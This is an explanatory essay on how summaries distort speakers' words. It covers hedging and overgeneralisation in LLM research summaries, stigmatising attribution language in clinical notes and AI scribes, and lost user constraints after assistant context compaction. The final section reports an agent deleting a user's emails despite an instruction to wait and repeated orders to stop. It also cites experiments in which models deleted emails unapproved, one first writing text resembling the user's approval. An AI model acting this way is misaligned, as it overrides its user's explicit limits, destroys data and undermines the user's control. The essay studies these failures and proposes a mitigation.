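Du and colleagues gave their models similar instructions, which included keeping hedged statements hedged. At best, 63% of the conditions in a summary kept their level of certainty. The models also left out fewer conditions. Multiplying the figures as before shows that between 33% and 42% of the original phrases stayed intact in the summaries for clinicians. That is a large improvement for a few extra lines of instructions, but more than half of the phrases were still lost or changed.

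### When the claim gets broader

A summary can keep a hedge and still overstate what someone said. Suppose the dizzy woman said that she felt faint on two mornings after taking the tablet. The summary "the tablet may cause dizziness" is suitably cautious, but it turns her account of those mornings into a claim about the tablet in general.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this kind of broadening in 4,900 research summaries written by ten models. They counted three changes: dropping the numbers or limits on who a finding applied to, moving the finding from the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation. In one change of tense, an abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of one kind, and the summary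 said that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion of this sort. So did 89 of the summaries of those abstracts by Llama 3.3 70B, 65 by ChatGPT-4o, 46 by DeepSeek and 31 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many of the broader claims still contained words such as "suggests" or "may", so counting hedges would have missed them.

Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the overall odds of a broad conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Setting the temperature to 0 cut those odds by 76% compared with 0.7, whereas Belem and colleagues found that it increased certainty distortion. These results are compatible because the first concerns how widely a claim applies and the second how sure it sounds, and the studies used different models. A temperature of 0 may therefore not make summaries more faithful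 in general.

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the comparison treats a difference in genre as an error. Grawitch argues that the abstract is one of the most cautious parts of a paper, that the discussion section routinely goes further, and that readers expect a summary to do some of that interpretation too. On this view, the study shows that models depart from the wording of abstracts, but not which departures are unreasonable.

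Peters and Chin-Yee wrote before this objection, but their paper partly answers it. Someone who asks only for a summary of a text is asking what the text claims, and its authors may have avoided a broader claim because they lacked the evidence for it. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with experts who had summarised 100 full medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions, and the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'. Grawitch answers that summaries for clinicians are another unusually restrained genre. That is fair, so the comparison weakens his objection but doesn't refute it.

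The objection is weaker for conversations. A researcher's discussion section gives readers some idea of how far the researcher would generalise, but a patient who describes two bad mornings gives no such indication. The clinician may well draw a wider conclusion from those mornings, and the note can record that conclusion as the clinician's.

No systematic retest of later models appears to have been published. Grawitch tried Peters and Chin-Yee's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using their article, and the same generalisations did not reliably appear. He calls this anecdotal, and he tested only one article. *Generics in science communication* (2026) covers a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.1, but examines how people and models interpret broad scientific claims, not how often models introduce them. Peters and Chin-Yee's figures are therefore a poor guide to current models,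 but we can't assume that newer models have improved, since most of the newer models in their study did worse than the older ones.

### Human writers do it too

Press officers and journalists exaggerated research findings long before they had language models. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that when people write about scientific findings, about 30% of the findings are stated more strongly as they pass between media outlets. They also ran their own judge on human-written, published news versions of their scientific sentences and found distortion of 23.9%. Distortion in the models' news versions ranged from 44% to 75%.

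This suggests that models change certainty more than journalists do, but the comparison isn't fair, because the journalists may have read the whole paper or interviewed its authors, while the models saw one sentence. Nobody has yet given both the same sentences and the same instructions. The result also depends heavily on which people the models are compared with. The experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* show that people can summarise research without broadening it much when their readers are doctors. For clinical notes, the relevant people are clinicians, whose own notes can also make doubtful claims sound more certain.

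### Spoken doubt

All of these measurements come from written text, and the most careful ones from single sentences. A radiologist who writes "cannot exclude" is using a standard phrase that colleagues know how to read, but a patient who says "I don't know, it could be the tablet, I suppose" is expressing doubt throughout the remark, and may also express it in a pause that the transcript leaves out. No published study appears to have measured certainty distortion in summaries of spoken dialogue.

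The closest test of this question used speech, though most of it was not conversation. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had a small model, Qwen2 7B, summarise the transcripts of 74 long Japanese videos about health. They counted conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "I wonder" and "kind of", separately from formal ones, such as "it is considered that". Formal hedges were more frequent in the summaries than in the transcripts. The paper's published rates imply that conversational hedges were roughly 80% less frequent in the summaries.

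Some of those conversational hedges were probably filler that a summary is better without. Words expressing certainty also became less common, so the summaries weren't simply more assertive. They no longer sounded like somebody talking, and they lost much of the emotional language, while technical and institutional terms became more frequent.

That change of style may affect how far a reader trusts the speaker. Wake and colleagues had another model classify each video as medically sound or not. Of the 64 videos they had labelled false or misleading, the model classified one as sound when given the full transcripts and 32 when given the summaries. Lost hedges can't be the whole explanation, because the summaries changed so much else. The reader was also a model rather than a person. A clinician might likewise put too much trust in a patient's hesitant guess after a note has rewritten it in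 polished language, but nobody has tested that.

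## How attribution and wording mark a speaker as believed or doubted

Besides changing how sure a speaker sounds, a summary can show how far the writer believes the speaker. If a man tells his doctor that his back hurts, the doctor could write "has back pain", "reports back pain" or "claims to have back pain". "Has" presents the pain as a fact. "Reports" presents it as something he said, without indicating whether it is true, and "claims" suggests that the doctor doubts him.

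The patient said the same thing in every case, and if his back does hurt, all three versions are accurate. A check for errors or missing hedges would pass all of them, but the next doctor could treat him quite differently depending on which version they read.

### Patients state, doctors note

In *Notes on the Sociology of Medical Discourse*, the sociologist Renee Anspach (1989) studied this choice of words among doctors in training. She observed 50 case presentations in two intensive care units for newborns and an obstetrics and gynaecology department, and analysed 100 of that department's written summaries. In a case presentation, a junior doctor describes a patient to senior colleagues.

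In this material, doctors "note", "observe" or "find" things, while patients "state", "report", "claim", "admit" or "deny" them. Scans "show" and "reveal" things, as if nobody had interpreted them. Doctors often leave themselves out, as in "the cervix were noted to be clear", which implies that anyone would have seen the same thing. A patient's statement usually keeps its attribution, which reminds listeners that they have only her word for it.

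The markers weren't consistent, though. In one written history, a pregnant woman "takes pre-natal vitamins daily" but "denies tobacco, alcohol, coffee, or tea". The doctor presumably had only her word for both. Anspach found that doctors used "denies" mainly for habits that could harm the patient or her baby, for allergies, and for symptoms that would normally accompany one the patient had mentioned. She suspects that, for allergies, the word protects the doctor, because if the patient reacts badly to a drug, the record shows that the patient gave the wrong information.

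Doctors could use the same wording against each other. In one case, a gynaecologist outside the hospital had missed a woman's cervical cancer because he hadn't done a smear test. The resident presenting the case first wrote that the cervix "was noted to be closed", then crossed out "noted" and wrote "described as". The resident evidently knew that writing "noted", unlike "described as", would mean vouching for the other doctor's examination.

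Some doctors accepted Anspach's reading of their language. Others told her that it was just a quick way to pass on information. She replies that equally short alternatives exist, and that a habit can carry assumptions whatever the speaker intends. That seems right, but she didn't test how listeners understood the words. A doctor who has read "denies chest pain" thousands of times may take it to mean that the patient has no chest pain.

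Patients may read it differently, and in the United States they can now see their notes online. Wilfand and Grubbs (2026), in *Beyond Words*, cite a study in which one in ten patients felt offended or judged by something in their notes.

### When two voices merge

But without the markers, readers may not be able to tell whose judgement they are reading. Aarseth, Natvig and colleagues (2017), in *‘Working is out of the question’*, analysed 33 certificates that Norwegian general practitioners wrote for patients seeking disability benefits. The officials who decide these claims never meet the patient, so they need to know what the doctor is vouching for.

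One certificate concerns a 50-year-old man with low back pain. Where the form asks how illness limits him, the doctor wrote, "Cannot sit or stand for long or short periods of time." This could be the doctor's assessment or the man's own description. Aarseth and colleagues point out that this ambiguity gives the statement a doctor's authority without committing the doctor to it. The ambiguity probably helped the patient here, though an official who noticed it might have trusted the whole certificate less.

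In another certificate, the wording casts doubt on the patient's account. The doctor writes that a man with a painful elbow takes painkillers that he "claims to have some effect", and that he is still not "healthy" enough to work. The quotation marks around "healthy" are in the original. The word "but" appears four times, each time setting one part of his account against another. The doctor never states disbelief, so the man has nothing definite to answer.

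These are close readings of a few documents, and the researchers didn't ask the doctors what they had meant. Only 40 of the 150 claimants they contacted agreed to take part, so the certificates may not be typical. But voices are also merged outside Norway, and by AI scribes as well as human writers. In the census by Fox and colleagues, AI scribes recorded a patient's telephone description of a rash as an examination finding.

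### Testimonial injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term *testimonial injustice* for when prejudice makes a listener give a speaker's word less credibility than it deserves. Kidd and Carel (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, argue that chronically ill people are especially vulnerable to it. Stereotypes portray them as confused, overemotional or so dominated by illness that they can't describe it accurately, and doctors short of time have little chance to learn otherwise. People who expect disbelief may eventually stop speaking up, so part of their account is missing from both the conversation and its summary.

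A doctor who doubts a patient's account because a blood test contradicts it isn't committing testimonial injustice. Kidd and Carel accept that some conditions, such as dementia, make people less reliable, and that patients often understand parts of their treatment less well than their doctors do. They object when doctors conclude from this that the patient's word is less credible in general.

A speaker can also be doubted during the conversation, before anyone writes a note. In *Implying implausibility and undermining versus accepting peoples’ experiences of suicidal ideation*, Bergen, Bortolotti and colleagues (2023) examined five video-recorded assessments of emergency department patients in England who had self-harmed or felt suicidal. In three of them, the practitioner undermined the patient's account, for example by contrasting what the patient was saying with an earlier remark about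 coping. These practitioners replaced the patient's account with their own, which they used to justify not offering further support.

The researchers picked those three from 46 recordings because they were particularly clear, so they don't show how common this is. But they show that a summary could attribute every remark to the right person and still leave readers with the practitioner's version, simply because the practitioner stated it more often and more firmly.

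Prejudice may even stop a listener from asking for someone's view. *Medical misogyny*, an article about women's healthcare in the UK, describes cases in which this happens because the listener assumes the view won't be credible. The note from a medical visit like this might not contain any wording that signals doubt.

A doctor's note can contain evidence of doubt, but it rarely shows whether the doubt was fair. Researchers study this indirectly by comparing groups. If doctors express more doubt about what one group of patients says, and illness or circumstances don't account for the difference, prejudice becomes a more likely explanation.

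### Searching the records for doubt

To make such a comparison, researchers need to know which words express doubt. Park, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records*, read 600 notes by 138 doctors at an American clinic and sorted the negative language into five categories. One category, questioning credibility, included the sentence "He claims that nicotine patches don't work for him." It also included quotation marks that cast doubt on both a diagnosis and the patient who believes it, as in a note that a patient takes a drug for "chronic bronchitis".

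They also found six categories of positive language. One was giving a patient's reasons in a way that reduces blame, such as "She has not been taking iron because it makes her constipated." The dizzy woman also had a reason for missing doses, but her note has only the label "non-adherent". Wilfand and Grubbs cite research in which labels like "resistant" and "noncompliant" appeared over 2.5 times more often in Black patients' charts than in white patients'.

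Park and colleagues didn't compare groups, and 80% of their patients were Black. Mary Catherine Beach, a co-author, has led two studies that did. In the first, her team counted quotation marks, judgement words such as "claims" and "insists", and evidentials (attribution markers such as "reports") in 9,251 notes about Black and White patients at one clinic. All three were more common in notes about Black patients. The odds that a note contained a judgement word were 56% higher, and the odds for quotation marks were 94% higher.

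Those gaps shrank to 25% and 48% after adjusting for who wrote each note. Some doctors used this language more often about all their patients, and Black patients were more likely to see those doctors. Individual prejudice is therefore a less complete explanation, but Black patients' notes still contained more of the doubting words. Differences between men and women were smaller. Only quotation marks were clearly more common in women's notes, with odds 22% higher.

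In a second, far larger study, *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) analysed 13 million notes about 1.5 million patients in one American health system. This time they left out quotation marks and evidentials, because writers often use them without expressing doubt. They also trained a model to take account of context, so that it would count "he insists he has stopped drinking", which questions the patient's honesty, but not "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist", which only makes him sound demanding.

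The table shows the odds of each kind of language relative to notes about White patients, adjusted for factors such as age, insurance, use of an interpreter, and diagnoses of addiction or severe mental illness. A figure of 1 means no difference.

| Language in the note | Black patients | Hispanic or Latino patients | Asian patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the patient's honesty | 1.16 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
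| Doubts the patient's ability to give an accurate history | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Praises the patient's ability to give an accurate history | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.30 |

The 0.95 values are too close to 1 to count as differences. For Black patients, the biggest gap was in phrases that question competence rather than honesty, such as "poor historian", which means a patient who gives a poor account of their own illness. Calling a patient a poor historian blames them, although a history can also be poor because the doctor rushed it or asked confusing questions.

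This explicit language is rare. The study's counts imply that it appears in about 1.1% of notes about Black patients and 0.7% of notes about White patients, a difference of about four notes in every thousand. Beach and colleagues think this is the "tip of an iceberg" because they counted only the most explicit wording. They may be right, but the study doesn't measure subtler wording. Even rare wording can matter, because the average patient had more than eight notes, and a single note calling a patient a "poor historian" can influence anyone who reads the record later.

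The researchers couldn't check whether any particular doubt was justified. They also didn't compare each clinician's notes about Black patients with the same clinician's notes about White patients, so some of the gap may again come from differences in which clinicians treat which patients. Terms for drug-seeking were less common in notes about Black patients, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on stereotypes. But the overall difference appeared in both studies, which used different methods, and it would be surprising if prejudice played no part in it.

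A group can also get less attention without being openly doubted. According to *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, an analysis of 1.8 million critical care notes, doctors attended less to the negative experiences of Black and Asian patients than to those of White patients. Asian patients did well on credibility language in the study by Beach and colleagues, so counting doubting words alone could miss this difference in attention.

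### Does the wording change treatment?

Goddu, O’Conor and colleagues (2018), in *Do Words Matter?*, tested this by randomly giving 413 medical students and residents one of two notes about the same fictional patient. He was a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. One note used neutral language and the other stigmatising language.

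Readers of the stigmatising note thought less of the patient. *Correction to* (2019), a notice that replaced some of the original figures, gives average attitude scores of 20.3 for that note and 25.1 for the neutral one, on a scale from 7 to 35. Residents who had read the stigmatising note also chose less intensive treatment for his pain, averaging 4.7 compared with 5.3 for those who had read the neutral note, on a scale from 2 to 7.

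Readers were randomly assigned to the notes, so the wording almost certainly caused the difference, but it is less clear which words did. Wilfand and Grubbs, who recommend the two notes for teaching, point out that the patient arrives "with 10/10 pain" in one and "stating he has 10/10 pain" in the other. But the stigmatising note also quotes him as having pain "all up in my arms and legs", which signals his race and class. The experiment shows the effect that a whole note full of such language can have. The effect of "stating" alone could be much smaller, or zero.

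The participants were trainees at one medical centre, deciding on pain relief for a hypothetical patient. With a real patient, they might have relied less on the note, or they might have seen what the note led them to expect. Comparing notes that differ by only one verb would show whether attribution markers matter by themselves.

### What clinicians add to AI drafts

Clinicians' edits are supposed to make an AI scribe's notes safer. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, checked whether these edits remove stigmatising language. They compared 66,297 sections of AI drafts with the versions clinicians finalised at the University of California, Irvine, between late 2023 and mid-2025. They used software to search both versions for 251 terms that earlier research had classed as stigmatising.

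At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. Clinicians removed a term from about 5% of sections and introduced one into about 8%. The words they added included "apparently", "unreliable", "adamant" and "poor historian".

At face value, this means clinicians make the notes more stigmatising, but the word list is crude, and the counts for individual terms show how much the result depends on it.

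| Term | Times in AI drafts | Times in final versions |
|---|---|---|
| control | 6,935 | 6,404 |
| believes | 3,440 | 3,251 |
| unsure | 1,841 | 1,594 |
| declined | 1,222 | 1,639 |
| states | 360 | 1,674 |
| apparently | 38 or fewer | 1,148 |
| All 251 terms | 19,877 | 23,116 |

"Control" and "believes" make up more than half of the mentions in the drafts. Many uses of "control" are probably harmless, as in "blood pressure under good control", but the software could not exclude them. The list also includes "failure", which could appear in "heart failure", and "non-alcoholic", which is part of the name of a liver disease. The 21.4% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many drafts stigmatise a patient.

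The increase is harder to dismiss because "control" and "believes" both became less common after editing and so can't explain it. Mentions of the other terms rose by about 42%, compared with 16% for the full list. "States" and "apparently" alone account for about three-quarters of the net increase. Clinicians added the more striking phrase "poor historian" only 11 times.

The result therefore depends largely on whether "states" and "apparently" express doubt. Beach's team counted both as judgement words in their first study and neither in their second. "States" is often a formal way of writing "says". "Apparently" is more distancing, but a doctor might use it about a letter from another hospital as well as about the patient. The data are fairly good evidence that clinicians distanced themselves from what they were recording, but much weaker evidence that they added stigma.

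A more basic problem is that the list penalises words that can be needed to preserve a patient's account. Suppose the scribe had written of the dizzy woman, "Believes the new tablet may be the cause but is unsure. Reluctant to continue." This is much closer to what she said than the original note, but "believes", "unsure" and "reluctant" are all on the list. A developer could improve a scribe's score by deleting her doubts and her objection.

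Zhou and colleagues had no notes written without a scribe, so their study can't show whether scribes increase or reduce stigmatising language overall. Some of the additions may also come from information outside the recorded conversation, such as old records. The study didn't separate results by clinician, so a few clinicians who often use the word "apparently" could account for much of its rise.

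### Keeping the source without adding doubt

Attribution markers create a dilemma for whoever writes the summary. Suppose a patient says that he stopped drinking in March. "Stopped drinking in March" presents his statement as fact, which Ramnath and colleagues would count as viewpoint distortion. A later doctor might rely on it when prescribing a drug that is dangerous with alcohol. "Claims to have stopped drinking in March" keeps the source but encourages the doctor to doubt him. "Says he stopped drinking in March" is better than either, but even "says" can sound sceptical if the note presents his other statements as facts.

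The pregnant woman's "denies tobacco" looks suspicious partly because the note mentions her vitamins without a word like "denies". If a note used the same plain verb for everything a patient said, readers could learn less about what the doctor privately believed. Software could probably keep to one verb more consistently than a busy doctor. The note would still contrast patients who "say" with doctors who "find", unless it also attributed the doctor's opinions to the doctor.

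Sometimes a doctor has good reason to doubt a patient, and the next reader needs to know. Stating the reason is more useful than hinting at the doubt. "Says he takes the tablet daily; last collected a prescription in June" still casts doubt on the patient, and Beach and colleagues describe this kind of juxtaposition as a way of undermining credibility. But the reader can check the prescription date, and the patient can explain the gap, perhaps by saying he had a spare box at home.

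AI scribes can introduce a doubtful tone that neither speaker used. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, the scribe turned a question about hearing voices into "denied auditory hallucinations". "Denied" is one of the markers that Anspach heard in case presentations in the 1980s, and the software presumably learned it from decades of notes. The word is especially awkward in psychiatry, where a reader may already suspect that a patient is hiding symptoms. "Says he does not hear voices" would still have attributed the statement to the patient and been closer to the actual exchange.

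The same scribe handled some gaps well. When the clinician had skipped part of the standard assessment, it wrote "not done", so a reader could tell a patient who had said no from one nobody had asked.

### Do models doubt some groups more than others?

The racial differences that Beach and colleagues found were in notes written by clinicians, and they don't show what a model would write. Zhou and colleagues didn't break down their results by race, sex or age, so we can't tell from their study whose drafts contained more of the listed terms or whose notes gained "apparently" in editing.

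A scribe may treat groups differently even if nobody tells it the patient's race, because names, dialect and the subject of the conversation provide clues. Dialect is also difficult to quote. Park and colleagues classed it as stereotyping when a doctor quoted a patient as saying that a bandage got "a li'l wet". A scribe that copied such phrases could pass on the stereotype, but always rewriting them in standard English would replace the patient's own words.

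Comparing notes about real male and female patients, or Black and White patients, can't settle the question alone, because the patients also differ in their illnesses and in what they say. The earlier finding that some models summarised White people's and women's life stories more faithfully has the same weakness. A fairer test would give a model two copies of a transcript that differ only in the patient's stated sex or ethnicity, then compare which statements it kept, which it attributed to the patient and which verbs it used. Changing only the label would miss any bias that comes from how people talk, so some pairs should also express the same content in different dialects.

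## When an assistant compresses its own conversation with a user

When an AI assistant fills its context window, it usually summarises its own conversation with the user and then works from that summary. Unlike an AI scribe, which writes up a conversation between two other people, the assistant is one of the speakers and decides what to keep of what the user said. Doctors who write their own notes are in the same position, and at the Veterans Affairs clinics their notes more often included topics that the doctors had raised.

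### How compaction works

Developers measure a model's input limit, called its context window, in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) explains how an agent, an assistant with tools for tasks such as reading files or deleting emails, reaches that limit. The agent's software can call the model dozens of times in response to one user message. Each time, it sends the conversation so far, including the user's messages, the model's replies and the results from the tools, so the input grows with every call.

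The software counts the tokens and starts compaction as they near the limit, by default at 90% of the window in UK AISI's software. The software then prompts a model, usually the one doing the job, to summarise the history. The default prompt for Claude, quoted in Amazon's documentation, gives the purpose as "continuity so you can continue to make progress towards solving the task". The summary should cover the state of the work, next steps and lessons learned, but the prompt doesn't mention conditions the user has set.

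The assistant then continues from the summary instead of the full history, and when the context window fills again, the next summary builds on the previous one. Anything the first summary left out stays out unless someone repeats it, and small changes in wording can add up, as they did when models repeatedly rewrote X-ray reports.

The user often has no cue that the assistant is compacting their conversation. In coding sessions collected by SyFI TraceLab at the University of Washington, 82.5% of compactions in OpenAI's Codex and 67% of those in Claude came in the middle of the agent's work, not after a message from the user.

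Most software stores the full history, but rereading it for every request would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues give an example of an 800,000-token history and a model that charges $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. A fresh 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes to write.

The model therefore has to write the summary before it knows what the next request will be. Tirmazi and colleagues compare this to a problem in which Alice has a lot of information and can send Bob one short message. Bob receives a question only after the message is sent, and he can't ask Alice anything. They prove that, for a given set of questions and error rate, the shortest adequate summary is as long as the shortest message Alice could send. If the possible questions are varied enough, no short summary is adequate.

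When a summary leaves out a standing instruction, lack of space doesn't explain the loss. "Don't delete anything until I confirm" is six words long, and summaries often run to several hundred.

The assistant can't easily discover the loss afterwards, because it no longer has the conversation to compare with the summary. *Facts as First Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) gave Claude 2,000 facts about drugs, compressed them to about a thirty-seventh of their length, and asked about 20 of them. Claude answered 40% of the questions correctly, and for the other 60% it said it no longer had the facts instead of making up answers. A direct question can therefore reveal a gap, but nobody asks an assistant that is about to delete an email whether the user told it not to.

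### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported a case like this on 23 February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant running on her Mac mini, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) describes her screenshots, which show the assistant running commands to delete emails in bulk while she asks what it is doing, tells it not to do that, and then twice tells it to stop, within about three minutes. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer to end it.

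Willison also quotes her explanation that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction.

This is plausible, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) makes clear that it rests on her own account. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the assistant's files, but thought she might have missed something. A leftover instruction could have contributed. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the assistant ignored her when she told it to stop.

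OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds of deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database describes an attempt to delete them.

### Repeating the incident in an experiment

In *Lost in Context Compaction* (August 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether compaction could cause this behaviour. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and tools to list, read and delete them. They asked it to suggest deletions and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarised it, and a scripted user sent a message such as "Keep going." None of the scripted messages approved a deletion.

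In 100 sessions, the model deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. In one session, the summary recorded the request for suggestions as a plan to delete promotional and spam emails, much as some AI scribes recorded a clinician's suggestions as decisions.

The summaries used for 25 of the 100 sessions still contained the instruction. The model deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

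Wang and colleagues continued each of 20 compacted conversations five times, with a different message each time, so their sample has only 20 summaries, and the instruction survived in 5 of them. They also had no sessions in which the model worked past 100,000 tokens with its history intact, so the length of the job could explain some of the deletions. But when they restarted from the same summaries and repeated the instruction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, which is good evidence that losing the instruction caused many of the deletions.

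Keeping an instruction in view doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Thirteen sessions still had deletions when the model had just been told to wait. In one, the model wrote something that sounded like the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails.

### How many constraints survive

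Yue's instruction was a side constraint, a standing rule about how a task may be done. Without it, the task is the same, but other ways of doing it become acceptable. Wang and colleagues built CONPACT, a test of how often such constraints survive compaction.

The researchers wrote 15 constraints, three for each of five types. Action constraints limit what the assistant does, and information constraints limit what it reveals or opens. Process constraints govern how it works, for example by requiring a web search before every answer. Preference constraints set a choice between equally good options, such as metric or imperial units, and output constraints cover the form of the reply.

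The researchers inserted each constraint at the start of 50 long chats, 50 records of work with tools and 50 research tasks. This gave 750 tests of each compaction method on each kind of conversation. Most conversations were about 100,000 tokens long. Retention is the share of constraints that GPT-5.4 judged to be still present after compaction. Its judgments matched a human annotator's in all 50 cases they both checked.

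| Compaction method | Chat | Work with tools | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less informative words | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.0% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, Anthropic's prompt | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 1.3% | 18.5% | 8.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 0% | 36.3% | 19.6% |
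| GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's prompt | 28.3% | 53.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Pi's prompt | 6.7% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

Pi is a coding assistant whose summarising prompt OpenClaw also uses. Unlike Anthropic's prompt, Pi's has a heading for constraints and preferences. The heading usually helped summaries retain them, but not in the chats, and retention was still unreliable.

Wang and colleagues report an average retention of 17% across all the figures in the table, but this average describes none of the methods well. The two methods that don't write a summary retained almost nothing. The three open models averaged about 9%. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 50%, but it was tested fewer times and on conversations about twice as long.

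None of these models was among the strongest of late 2026. GPT-5.4 mini is a smaller version of a model from March, and the three open models can run on a single graphics processor. The chats are also artificial because each joins about 128 separate conversations end to end. A model could reasonably treat a condition from the first conversation as irrelevant by the last.

To use more natural material, the researchers took 126 constraints from GitHub issues, where people report software problems or request changes, and paired them with records of coding agents working on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, apparently because the agents sometimes repeated a constraint as they worked.

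### Whether the assistant still complies

CONPACT also tests behaviour. After compaction, a model gets a request and two possible responses, one that respects the constraint and one that breaks it. A model that has never seen the constraint will still choose the right response fairly often, so Wang and colleagues correct for this with a measure called effective retention:

Effective retention = (C − B) / (U − B)

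C is the share of compliant choices after compaction. B is the share when the model has the full history but nobody stated the constraint. U is the share when the constraint is added after the summary, right before the request.

For gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt, on work with tools, C was 60.7%, B was 46.1% and U was 98.4%. Effective retention is therefore (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1), or about 28%. Although the raw compliance of 60.7% looks much better, the constraint had only about 28% of the effect it could have had.

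But the formula overstates the effect of compaction. With the full history, including the constraint, the model complied only 65.1% of the time. Using that figure for C gives an effective retention of 36%, so most of the shortfall existed before compaction. An instruction has less influence at the start of a 100,000-token context than just before the request.

A second test isolates the effect of compaction better. For six of the constraints, the researchers let the model write its own reply or use a tool instead of choosing between two responses. The model followed the constraint 73% of the time with the full history and 32% after compaction, compared with 28% when nobody had stated the constraint. In this test, compaction removed nearly all the effect of stating the constraint. These figures exclude replies that the judge couldn't classify.

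### Length, position and wording

Summaries of shorter conversations kept constraints much better. In work with tools, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the conversations grew. The summaries hardly grew, so they had far less room for each remark. With Pi's prompt, gpt-oss-120b's summaries averaged 533 tokens for a 10,000-token conversation and 631 for one ten times as long.

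Constraints stated later were more likely to survive. In work with tools, the same model kept 36% of the constraints stated at the start, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those at the end. In debate summaries, by contrast, people who spoke in the middle often fared worst. Wang and colleagues think later constraints survived more often because they were closer to the summarising prompt, which comes after the conversation. Halving the length of the conversations raised retention for constraints at the start and in the middle but barely changed it for those at the end, as this explanation predicts. Users often state their conditions when they set the task, which makes those conditions more likely to be lost.

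Repeating a constraint raised retention a lot up to about ten mentions and hardly at all after thirty. Emphasising it with "This is an important constraint" also raised retention, from 24% to 38% with gpt-oss-120b and Pi's prompt. Adding "For the rest of this session" as well made no further difference.

Preferences tended to survive best and process constraints worst, though the order varied between kinds of conversation. Even preferences averaged only 36% with the best open configuration.

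### Stronger models and real users

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable models on long software jobs. In one, an agent had to rebuild a program without copying it, going online or wrapping the original in new code. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 of these three rules, those by GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76, and those by the older GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. The summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

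Across the models, about 0.9 rules were missing on average after the first compaction and 1.9 by the tenth. The GPT models compacted more often and dropped more rules, so they probably account for some of that increase.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 constraints. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints (about 75% according to a second model acting as judge), far more than in CONPACT. Different underlying models, and users who stay on one project, may explain much of the gap.

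Summaries dropped 6% of the users' requirements for what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of their limits on what to change. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without those instructions and limits, though not correctly. An agent can also work out what it was building by rereading its own files, but the user's instructions and limits are often only in the conversation.

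It is less clear how much harm dropping constraints does. When dropped constraints became relevant again, the agents broke 7 of 24 (29%), compared with 26 of 137 (19%) for constraints that the summaries had kept. The difference could easily be chance, and Salle and colleagues don't claim that dropping a constraint causes violations. The inbox experiment is better evidence of cause, because its sessions started from the same summaries, with and without the instruction.

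### A separate list of constraints

Wang and colleagues propose keeping constraints in a list separate from the summary. As each user message arrives, a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, checks whether it contains an instruction meant to last. If so, the model rewrites the instruction as one sentence and adds it to the list. After each compaction, the software attaches the list to the end of the summary.

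| | Chat | Work with tools | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average retention in the compacted text | 1.1% | 11.6% | 5.4% |
| Retention in the list | 90.3% | 93.7% | 95.1% |
| Compliance without the list | 53.9% | 54.4% | 53.7% |
| Compliance with the list | 93.4% | 96.2% | 96.3% |

The extra work took at most about 13 seconds for a chat with about 257 user messages, and a small fraction of a second for a research task with only one. Neither the assistant nor the summarising model needs retraining. Adding a line to Anthropic's prompt asking for every lasting constraint was simpler but much less effective. Retention in the chats reached only 25% or 38%, depending on the model.

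Compliance is far higher with the list than with the full history. The list comes just before the next request, where instructions have the most influence, so it could help even in a long, uncompacted conversation.

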